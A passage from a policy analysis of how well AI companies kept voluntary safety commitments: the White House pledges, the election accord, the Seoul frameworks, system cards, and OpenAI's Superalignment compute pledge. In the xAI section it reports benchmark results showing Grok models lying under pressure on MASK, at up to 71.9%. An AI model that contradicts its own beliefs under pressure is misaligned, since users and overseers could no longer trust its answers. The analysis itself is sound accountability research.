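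Most of the successful monitoring was of organizations that also had legal standards to meet, including the plants in Gujarat, the facilities under the Clean Air Act and the water systems in Massachusetts. Monitoring may work mainly because someone with power can use it to decide when to act. If so, it would do much less for voluntary AI commitments that no authority can enforce than it did in these studies.

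The small number of AI developers could be an advantage. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the programme that American nuclear operators set up after the accident at Three Mile Island, which an earlier study by Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The nuclear programme involved even fewer companies than Responsible Care, and they could watch one another closely. But the operators faced little competition, because the government regulated their market, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish those who fell short. On one occasion the industry's own body passed its findings to the commission, which ordered a plant to shut down. AI developers are also few, but they hardly resemble the nuclear operators in the other respects. They compete fiercely, and a developer could lose its lead through a delay that would only inconvenience a power station.

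The older studies of other industries are a better guide to whether companies break their promises than to whether they rewrite them. A chemical company could ignore the Responsible Care codes but could not rewrite them by itself, and no water supplier could lower the legal standard for its own water. An AI developer that wrote its own safety framework can change the text whenever it likes.

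## The White House commitments of 2023, scored commitment by commitment

Sixteen companies made the same eight promises to the White House, and Wang and colleagues scored every company on every promise. This makes the commitments a good first test of the two-factor hypothesis. Wealth, staff or sincerity may explain why one company scores higher than another, but they are a much weaker explanation for why one promise scores higher than another, because each promise's average covers the same sixteen companies.

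### How the scoring worked

The commitments contain no test of whether a company has met them. Wang and colleagues therefore cut the text into thirty verbatim excerpts, between two and seven per commitment, and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to employees whose jobs require it. They scored sixteen companies on all thirty indicators, which gave 480 scores.

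The researchers read each company's blog posts, technical reports and product policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They counted nothing published after 31 December 2024. Two of them scored all 480 items independently and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Companies earned slightly more than half of the available points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers disagreed on the other 117 items mainly because the commitments are ambiguous and some companies document more than others. The whole team settled those scores by discussion.

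The scores date from the end of 2024 and do not describe what the companies do now. They concern models such as OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, which newer models have since replaced. The commitments were already due by then, because the White House had announced that the companies were making them "immediately", and Apple, the last to sign, had had five months.

A point means that the company, by its own account, kept that part of the promise. A zero probably means a breach if the promised act was public, such as publishing a report, but if the act was private, outsiders cannot tell whether the company did it. The scoring could also be stricter than the promise. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, but the researchers scored each company's flagship model whether or not it qualified. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model that was not the most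 powerful in the industry.

### From watermarks to model weights

The promise to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images scored highest, at 92.2%. Half of the companies passed by default, because their flagship models produced neither. The remaining eight averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Of these, Apple scored zero and Stability AI lost a point on audio only. The other six all sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains a common standard for documenting where an image or recording came from.

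This promise belongs at the public step of the verifiability scale, because anyone can generate an image and look for the label. Its cost is low, since companies can share the work of developing a standard. Both placements are debatable. The companies promised "robust" marks, and checking whether a mark survives cropping or a screenshot takes more skill. The researchers did not test this. A company could also lose customers who want their images to pass as real. Adobe and Microsoft helped found the coalition in 2021, two years before the White House commitments, so the high score is better evidence that these companies already favoured labelling than that the promise changed their behaviour.

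At the other end is the security of model weights, for which Wang and colleagues give two averages: 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body of the paper. They report that eleven companies scored zero and that the highest score was 66.7%. Even if the remaining five had all reached the highest score, the average would have been

(5 × 66.7% + 11 × 0%) / 16 = 20.8%

The 22.9% average contradicts the paper's own account, so 17% is the figure to use. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 66.7% each, Amazon and Google scored 33.3% each, and the rest scored zero, which gives 17%. The higher average comes from giving Palantir full marks by default because it isn't a frontier developer, although the abstract lists it among the companies that scored zero.

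Wang and colleagues also report the overall mean inconsistently, as 54% in the published paper's abstract, 53.3% in its text and 52% in the abstract on the journal's website. The sixteen company scores listed in the text average 52.5%, and giving Palantir its three default points would raise that to 53.1%. A difference of a point or two hardly matters when the averages for individual commitments range from 17% to 92%.

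The contrast between weight protection and watermarking is very weak support for verifiability as a predictor. Weight protection is mostly hidden from outsiders, and the scores measure what companies disclosed. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all offer security services to their clients, but they scored zero because they did not state that they protect their own models in the same way. Some of the zeros may reflect real neglect, but we cannot conclude from the low average that companies are less likely to keep promises outsiders can't check.

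Disclosure also affected the scores for red-teaming, or testing for dangerous behaviour. Seven companies passed on internal red-teaming and eight on external red-teaming, although bringing in outsiders normally costs more. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI did not pass the internal indicator but passed the external one because they had taken part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Salesforce reported nineteen internal exercises but received no credit for them because it had not said which risks they covered.

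### Joining a forum and sharing information

The parts of the information-sharing commitment can be compared more closely because they concern the same subject. All sixteen companies had joined a forum for developing safety standards. Nine (56.3%) received credit for sharing safety information with other companies, and only Anthropic and OpenAI (12.5%) received credit for sharing it with a government.

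Joining a forum is public and has a low cost. Sharing information belongs at the restricted step, because the recipients know whether they have received anything and the public generally doesn't. Its cost is medium, since the company reveals things it would otherwise keep secret. The scores fall as the cost rises and the promise becomes harder to check, as the two-factor hypothesis predicts. But cost and verifiability change together here, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

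The drop from 56.3% to 12.5% is also hard to attribute to cost. A developer probably risks at least as much by describing its model's weaknesses to a competitor as by describing them to an official who will keep them confidential. If cost were decisive, sharing with other companies should have been rarer than sharing with officials.

A difference in the standard of evidence is a better explanation. Most companies that passed on sharing with other companies did so because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The scorers did not require evidence that members had shared anything. They were stricter about sharing with governments. Every signatory belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency had set up, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave it non-public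 information, so membership earned no credit. Anthropic and OpenAI passed because they had signed agreements that gave the institute access to their models. If consortium membership had been enough, all sixteen companies would have passed on sharing with government.

The wording also differs. The signatories promised to "establish or join" a forum, which is a definite act that a company can complete quickly. They promised only to "work toward" sharing information, which a company could do for years without succeeding. The perfect score for joining may therefore be due as much to precise wording as to low cost or publicity.

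### What companies report about their own models

Cost is easier to study in the commitment on public reporting. Companies promised to publish information, so one that discloses nothing has not kept the commitment, and there is little of the usual doubt about what a score of zero means. Wang and colleagues divided the commitment into seven parts, all of which anyone can check.

| What the company promised to report | Companies that did (of 16) |
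|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Effects on societal risks such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also serves as advertising. Fewer than a third published the results of tests that tried to make the model misbehave. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described how they ran these tests but not what they found. They had already paid for the tests, and adding the results would have taken little staff time. They may have withheld the results to avoid embarrassment or to avoid giving attackers ideas.

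This is the study's best evidence that companies are less likely to keep promises that go against their interests. The three-step cost scale is too coarse to show this, because all seven parts require someone to write a few pages and so count as low-cost. Depth describes the difference better, because without a promise a company would still publish its model's capabilities but might well not publish a list of successful attacks.

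The gap is probably smaller than it looks in the raw numbers, though. Palantir may have had no adversarial results to publish, since the researchers found no evidence that it did any red-teaming. The scorers also judged safety evaluations strictly. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published some, but failed because the evaluations did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The promise also allows companies to withhold findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish.

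### Where the promises fall on the two scales

The table places the main promises on the scales and gives the strongest reason to change each placement. Each score is either the average for a whole commitment or the share of companies that passed a single indicator.

| Promise | Score | Verifiability | Cost | Reason to place it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a forum on safety standards | 100% | Public | Low | None that matters |
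| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92.2% (83.9% where it applies) | Public | Low | Outsiders can't easily judge how robust the marks are |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | Public | Low | Some schemes are by invitation only, and sorting reports takes skilled staff |
| Publish results of adversarial testing | 31.3% | Public | Low | Medium cost if the results help competitors or attackers |
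| Help citizens understand AI | 0% | Public | Low | The wording is so vague that outsiders may disagree about what counts |
| Share safety information with other companies | 56.3% | Restricted | Medium | Low cost if the company chooses harmless information |
| Share safety information with governments | 12.5% | Restricted | Medium | Low cost if officials keep it confidential |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Hidden | Low | Employees would notice lax access, and strict controls slow research |

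None of these promises has a high cost. The White House did not ask any company to withhold a product or stop work that its competitors would continue. The scores therefore test the hypothesis about cost only among low-cost promises, and cannot show whether companies keep promises that threaten their revenue.

Promises that are both public and low-cost scored from zero to 100%. If verifiability and cost were the main influences, these promises should have had similar scores. The variation probably has several causes, including vague wording, strict scoring and how much the companies already wanted to do what they promised. Strict scoring partly explains the zero for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI got no credit for a $2 million fund it had set up with Microsoft to educate voters and vulnerable communities about AI, because the fund covered only AI's capabilities, not its nature, limitations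 or impact.

### The trouble with bug bounties

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, fit the hypothesis least well. A bounty only works if people know about it, so its existence is easy to verify, and it costs little by these companies' standards. Yet the commitment averaged only 34.4%, the second-lowest score after model-weight security, and half of the companies scored zero.

Part of the low score comes from the scoring method. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promise to set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Either would be enough, but Wang and colleagues scored the alternatives as separate indicators, so a company that did only one received half marks. Google, for instance, extended its existing programme to cover generative AI and scored 50%, although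 this fulfilled the commitment. Eight companies passed at least one indicator, so scoring the promise as worded would give 50%.

That is still a poor result for something so easy to do and to check. Several companies came close. Apple already had a bounty programme and had expanded it to the servers that run its AI, but not to the AI systems themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty programme without saying that it covered its AI. Extending an existing programme can't be very expensive, so cost probably doesn't explain these failures. Reclassifying bounties as costly because so many companies are now known to have failed would be judging the promise's cost by whether companies kept it.

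The companies that offered bounties were mostly the leading developers. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum passed at least one of the two indicators, but of the other ten companies, only Adobe and Inflection did. The leading developers had more experience running such programmes, and journalists and campaigners were watching them more closely. Outsiders could have checked whether Stability AI offered a bounty, but few had much reason to. If attention explains the difference, whether anyone actually checks a commitment matters more than its verifiability.

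Wang and colleagues suggest a less flattering connection with research by Longpre and others, who argued that AI companies' policies discourage outside testing by making researchers fear legal action. A company that dislikes outside testing will get little benefit from paying for it. That would help explain why companies scored so much lower on bounties than on watermarks, even though both are public and inexpensive.

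### Differences between companies

Scores varied more between types of promise than between companies, which is the opposite of what should happen if norms inside companies were the main influence. The standard deviation of the companies' overall scores was 19.5 percentage points, while the standard deviation across the thirty indicators was 4.9 companies out of sixteen, or about 31 points. Averages over fewer scores vary more by chance, but that accounts for only a small part of the difference. This doesn't mean that verifiability and cost were responsible, since indicators also differ in how vague they are and how strictly the researchers scored them.

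Scores differed widely between companies, with OpenAI at 83.3% and Apple at 13.3%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for non-members, and every member scored higher than every non-member. Membership itself earned points on two indicators, but without those the gap would still be about 30 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also found that companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher than those that signed that September, 69.0% to 44.6%. They suggest that the early signatories' business practices better matched the commitments. The July group was made up of the six companies in the Forum by the time of the scoring, plus Inflection, which never joined. Inflection scored 36.7%, no better than most of the later signatories. The July group's higher score therefore comes entirely from the Forum's members, though one company is weak evidence about the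 effect of signing early.

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum predicts a company's score better than its size does. Apple and Nvidia are among the most valuable companies in the world and scored 13.3% and 50%, while Anthropic, which was much smaller, scored 80%. The commitments were mainly about the most powerful models, which the Forum's members were building, so members had more to report. They also had larger safety teams to write the reports. Their higher scores therefore don't show that joining the Forum made them keep their promises.

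### The election accord of 2024

A separate set of promises provides a partial check on these results. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 27 technology companies signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. They pledged to use technology against AI-generated content meant to deceive voters, to run educational campaigns and to be transparent about their work. In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviews how well the companies kept these pledges.

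The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) divides the accord into eight commitments and rates each company on each one as met, partly met, or not reported or not done. It excuses companies from commitments that do not apply to them, so Arm, which designs computer processors, did not have to show that it had policies on deceptive posts. Excusing them avoids the automatic passes that inflated the White House score for watermarking. But the ratings rest entirely on the companies' own reports. The Brennan Center says it assumed good faith and accepted their claims as truthful.

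The companies had three opportunities to report. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask what they were doing, and 85% of them gave him some information. Fewer than half posted an update on the accord's own website that September. The Brennan Center asked all 27 for more information in December, and 12 replied. Only six reported all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

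Transparency to the public was one of the eight commitments. Posting an update costs almost nothing, and anyone can see whether a company has done it, so the hypothesis predicts that nearly all the companies would post one. Most did not. This is a poor result but not a clear-cut breach, because the accord did not specifically require an update on that website, and a company could have published its policies elsewhere.

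The companies' willingness to answer seems to have depended on who was asking. Replying to a senator takes about as much work as posting an update, but a company that ignores a committee chairman risks a hearing or a hostile bill. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that persuasion works better when the persuader has stronger measures in reserve. Neither verifiability nor the cost of keeping a promise accounts for this difference, because the change was in the consequences of staying silent.

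There are other possible explanations. Warner wrote before the American presidential election, when the subject was urgent, and the Brennan Center wrote after it. The reviewers also asked companies for information beyond what they had already provided, so some companies may have had nothing to add. The requests were also easy to overlook. The reviewers sent one, which the Brennan Center (2025) later published, to Amazon's press office a week before Christmas, asking for a statement by mid-January on both the White House commitments and the accord.

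The companies that did report often said little. Across the three opportunities to report, they addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. Google gave details, including a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X assured Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain what they did about it. The Brennan Center notes that the accord had no agreed measures of progress and no provision for independent checks. It recommends that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for auditors, under the supervision of independent experts. Auditors of the plants in Gujarat began to report pollution more truthfully under a similar arrangement.

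In both reviews, companies carried out easily described commitments more reliably than they accounted for the others. The reviews are not fully independent, however, because several of the largest companies signed both sets of commitments and both groups of reviewers relied on the companies' own statements.

The accord also applied only to elections in 2024, so companies could stop doing what they had promised after those elections without breaking or rewriting a commitment. Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (June 2026) called on technology companies to commit to the accord for future elections and to publish regular transparency reports.

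## Promises to publish safety frameworks and system cards

Publishing a document costs a company little, and anyone can see whether it has been published. If companies break even these promises, that is strong evidence against the two-factor hypothesis. The Seoul commitments are a fairly clear test because they also set a deadline, the summit that opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

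METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included eleven companies in mid-March 2025. One of them, the coding start-up Magic, had joined the commitments only after the Seoul summit, and xAI had published only a draft. Nine of the sixteen original signatories therefore had a finished framework on time.

| Outcome | Original signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | 9 |
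| Kept on a loose reading | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Late | xAI | 1 |
| Breached, as of December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 4 |

It is unclear whether IBM and Samsung kept the promise. In March 2025 METR described their publications as "similar documents", but it has never counted them as full frameworks. IBM's document summarised its existing governance practices and had no policy for severe risks, while Samsung's covers AI that runs on its devices. Eleven of the sixteen kept the promise (69%) if IBM and Samsung are counted as having done so, and nine (56%) if they are not.

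By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks among the signatories, who then numbered twenty. The additions to the original group were Magic and Nvidia, which had not been on the list in March. METR named six signatories that still had no framework: the four in the table plus 01.AI and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had joined later. Companies have continued to revise their frameworks, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's from 2026 alone. But California has required the largest developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so a new framework is no longer good evidence that companies keep voluntary promises.

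The deadline seems to have had an effect. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks when they signed, so their compliance is little evidence of this. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in early February 2025, in the days before the summit. Five companies in three countries are unlikely to have finished their policies at the same time by chance. The promise probably changed when they published, though it may not have changed anything else.

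The failures followed much the same pattern as under the White House commitments. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum met the deadline, while only three of the other ten signatories did. A lack of capacity may explain some of this, since Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed. It is a weaker explanation for Mistral or Zhipu, because Cohere is also fairly small and published something. Differences in outside attention may also have contributed, since governments, journalists and campaigners were all waiting for Google's framework, while probably few people were waiting for the Technology Innovation Institute's.

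### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed twelve frameworks and scored Anthropic's highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. Counting published documents gives these two frameworks equal weight.

The Seoul signatories had promised to define how much risk would be intolerable, but the frameworks did this poorly. Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified dangers. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, so their frameworks describe no independent check inside the company on whether staff follow the policy.

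These scores do not measure whether companies kept the Seoul promise. Because the criteria come from older industries, a company could do everything it promised at Seoul and still score badly. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

That figure makes it hard to blame the low scores on the field's immaturity, because each of those practices already appears in some company's framework. An employee could copy them out in a few weeks at most. The harder part comes later, when a precise threshold prevents the company from releasing something. Publishing a framework is therefore easy partly because each company decides how strict its own framework is.

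The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, compared the companies' documents with the Seoul text. Nine days after the summit opened, it reported that most of the sixteen signatories had not delivered everything they promised, including Meta, which had published on time. The test was strict, since a company failed if it missed one component, and the group campaigns for tougher rules. Even so, its result is compatible with the table above, because most companies published a framework but most of those frameworks left out something the companies had promised to include.

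Sociologists use the term symbolic compliance for adopting the visible form of a rule without changing practice. The description fits some signatories better than others. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all added stronger protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Their frameworks describe this kind of response, and it took more effort than writing a policy, though the evidence comes from the companies themselves. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) summarises the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, in which the same three developers led the field on safety frameworks and information sharing. Among these leaders, publication accompanied some change in practice, but there is little evidence either way for a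 company like Cohere.

### Late and missing system cards

The White House signatories promised to report on each significant new model, and the Seoul signatories promised to be open about how they assess risk. Companies normally do both in a system card. Three of the best-known developers released models without one in the spring and summer of 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card in mid-April, about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that the card would follow once the model was more widely available. Critics replied that the public was already using the model. They also complained that the card lacked detail and did not mention Google's own Frontier Safety Framework. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google answered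 that it was honouring its commitments. The fair outcome is *late*, because the model was among the strongest on the market and its release was public despite the experimental label.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. This is a better excuse than Google's, because OpenAI was already selling stronger models and so the White House text of July 2023 did not cover GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 was much better at programming than GPT-4o, which did have a card, so customers were getting new capabilities without a new safety report. On a loose reading, the promise was not yet due, and the case does not count as a breach.

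xAI had the weakest position. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card at all and, according to Fortune (2025), did not respond when asked whether one existed. The company had never signed the White House commitments, but it had signed at Seoul. A card for Grok 4 appeared on 20 August, about six weeks after the model.

Google and xAI published the missing cards within weeks, and OpenAI had an arguable case that it owed none. Companies kept these easy, public promises better than a list of scandals would suggest. The problem was lateness, and a late card loses much of its value because people want to know about a model's dangers before millions of others are using it. Publishing on time may be harder than it seems. Writing the card takes little work, but if the safety tests are unfinished on launch day, the company must either delay the launch or release the model without the results.

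Google and OpenAI disputed whether they had to publish the documents yet, or at all, but did not deny that the documents were missing. An outsider can check whether a card exists, but the company decides which releases are experimental and which models are at the frontier, so it can still dispute whether it broke a promise that looks verifiable.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Companies can make a vague framework more specific by putting a number in it. xAI did this, and the result is the most instructive failure in the group.

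xAI published its draft framework on the day of the Paris summit. *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (xAI, 2025) had a table with a column for thresholds, but xAI wrote that it would choose the benchmarks and set the thresholds for malicious use "in a future version". The figures for hacking ability that Grok 4 later exceeded were therefore provisional. xAI gave itself until 10 May to finish. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that it had missed that date as well. xAI (2025) published a full framework on 20 August, six months after the Seoul deadline and more than three months after its own.

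The new version set an easily understood limit for deployment. A system had to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark of 1,000 questions, so it could lie on 49% of them and still meet the limit. MASK compares a model's answer when asked neutrally with its answer under pressure to lie. A model counts as dishonest on a question if it has a consistent belief about the answer and contradicts that belief under pressure.

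Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a model designed to write software. The model's dishonesty rate on the MASK test was 71.9%. xAI released it anyway, arguing that the result raised no serious concern because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. But elsewhere in the card, xAI acknowledged that customers could use it as a general chat model, and gave this as its reason for running the test.

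The argument is a weak reading of the framework, because the sentence that set the limit applied it to "system deployment" and made no exception for coding models. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, Gallagher adds that dishonesty may matter more in a coding model, because such models act on their own for long stretches and a person may not check each step. Drew reported the release as a violation about a month later, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. By the definitions used here, xAI breached its promise.

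Later models did better, although the test changed along the way.

| Model | Date of card | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | MASK | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
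| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers. They suggest a second breach, since customers could run the model in a mode that exceeded the limit. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), both modes passed, but one scored 49%, just under the limit. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on that score is about three percentage points either way, so a different set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit.

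In 2026 the company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, changed how it marked the test. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) says that an answer no longer counted as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. This is a reasonable correction, because playing a role isn't lying. But the 50% limit set for the old test cannot be meaningfully applied to the new one, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% was due to a more honest model and how much to more lenient marking. SpaceXAI also described the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", whereas it was still a condition of deployment in the framework that xAI (2025) had issued at the end of December.

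A precise, public number did little to settle the dispute. Everyone agreed on the score, since xAI had published it, but they disagreed about which products the limit covered, and nobody outside the company had the authority to decide. The December framework gives xAI still more room, because it says that for some types of release the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

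The choice of benchmark also made the breach easier to excuse. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe from a misaligned model. If that is right, xAI could exceed its limit without putting anyone in much more danger, and it could expect a milder reaction than if the benchmark measured something people fear.

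The case is evidence against verifiability as a predictor and for cost. xAI kept the easy part of its promise, though late, by publishing a framework and a card, but broke the part that would have delayed a product. Staying within the limit would probably have delayed the product rather than cancelled it, because xAI later reported that training Grok 4.1 to be honest had reduced its rate of lying. The simple decision rule predicts that a company almost certain to be caught will rewrite a costly promise in advance. xAI instead broke the promise openly and left the text unchanged, presumably because it expected to lose very little.

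### System cards in 2026

By the middle of 2026 the leading American developers were routinely publishing system cards. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* cites cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and the pair Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and takes its rivals' scores on a hacking test from them. Even xAI, which had no cards before August 2025, now produces one for each main release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and its card is dated 14 July. If that was the card's first version, it was six days late, compared with six weeks for Grok 4.

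Disputes about which releases need a card have continued. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. According to Gallagher, Google first told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google did not confirm this, but if she is right, the public used a frontier model for a week before its card was published.

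The cards vary in content as much as the frameworks do. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, devotes nearly all of its eight pages to safety. Three months later, xAI said the Grok 4.5 card was mainly meant to describe what the model could do, and it put programming and office work before the safety results. Such a card keeps the promise to publish, but it also serves as advertising, as the capability reports under the White House commitments did.

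A company that discloses problems in a system card can be criticized for them. In its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, OpenAI conceded on page 29 that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the framework (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The evidence against xAI also came from a system card. Because system cards make other promises easier to check, including some that cost far more to keep, companies have a reason to leave out unfavorable details.

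Readers also cannot easily tell whether a card is accurate. xAI uses a private set of prompts in several languages to test whether its models refuse dangerous requests. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, it discovered that the results in its earlier cards covered only the English prompts, and it published a correction. Outsiders do not have the prompts, so they could not have found the mistake by repeating the test.

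## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for alignment research

OpenAI's best-known promise about safety research was more expensive than xAI's limit on dishonesty and much harder to check. In July 2023 the company announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems far smarter than themselves. It also promised the problem a fifth of its computing power, or "compute", most of which comes from specialised chips.

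### What the 20% was a share of

In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, which means making superintelligent systems follow human intent. The 20% applies to compute secured by July 2023, and the four years end in July 2027. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. It did not specify a unit of measurement or a yearly schedule.

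Some readers took the promise to be larger than it was. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", which omits that the 20% was of the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023 and assigns all of it to one team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said that nobody had told the team how to calculate its share. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

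A made-up example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and its capacity triples every year. OpenAI would then do 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or 4,000 over the four years.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
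| 20% of the July 2023 capacity each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the July 2023 capacity each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 1% of the July 2023 capacity for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

The most generous reading gives the team forty times as much computing power as the least generous. Most of that gap comes from growth in OpenAI's capacity, and if capacity had stayed flat, the first two rows would be identical. Growth makes no difference in the first year, but the team could expect anything from 1 unit to 20 that year, depending on the schedule. "Secured" is also unclear, because it might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would raise the figure in every row except the first.

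Because the base is fixed, the promise also gets cheaper with time. By the fourth year of the example, all 20 units owed under the narrowest readings are less than 1% of that year's computing. The pledge belongs among the high-cost promises if OpenAI owed the team a fifth of its chips immediately, but it might cost very little if OpenAI could wait until 2027.

### The team's ten months

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike, who had run the company's earlier alignment work. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his own resignation on 17 May. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining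 members. According to The Blaze, Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike, "he's right we have a lot more to do".

According to Kahn, half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work alleged that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said that the team got far less through the ordinary budget, which the company reassesses every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. They also said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

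Kahn's sources gave no figure for how much computing power the team received. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation and puts the team's share at 1% to 2%. If that is right, OpenAI fell far short of what most people thought it had promised. That share still would not prove a breach of the promise's exact wording, because the last row of the table allows for 1% or 2% in the early years.

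### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In a letter dated 22 July 2024, five senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources" to safety research (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They too left out the 2023 base. They asked what steps the company was taking if the answer was yes, and requested the actual percentage only if it was no.

BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the senators in a letter that the company would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research "over multiple years". Kwon added that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

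OpenAI has a point about the team, since it did say in the 2023 post that it expected others to contribute. But "safety-related research" is a much wider category than superintelligence alignment. The 2023 post described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer, and under the 2024 wording those efforts could count towards the 20%. "Multiple years" is also less specific than four years.

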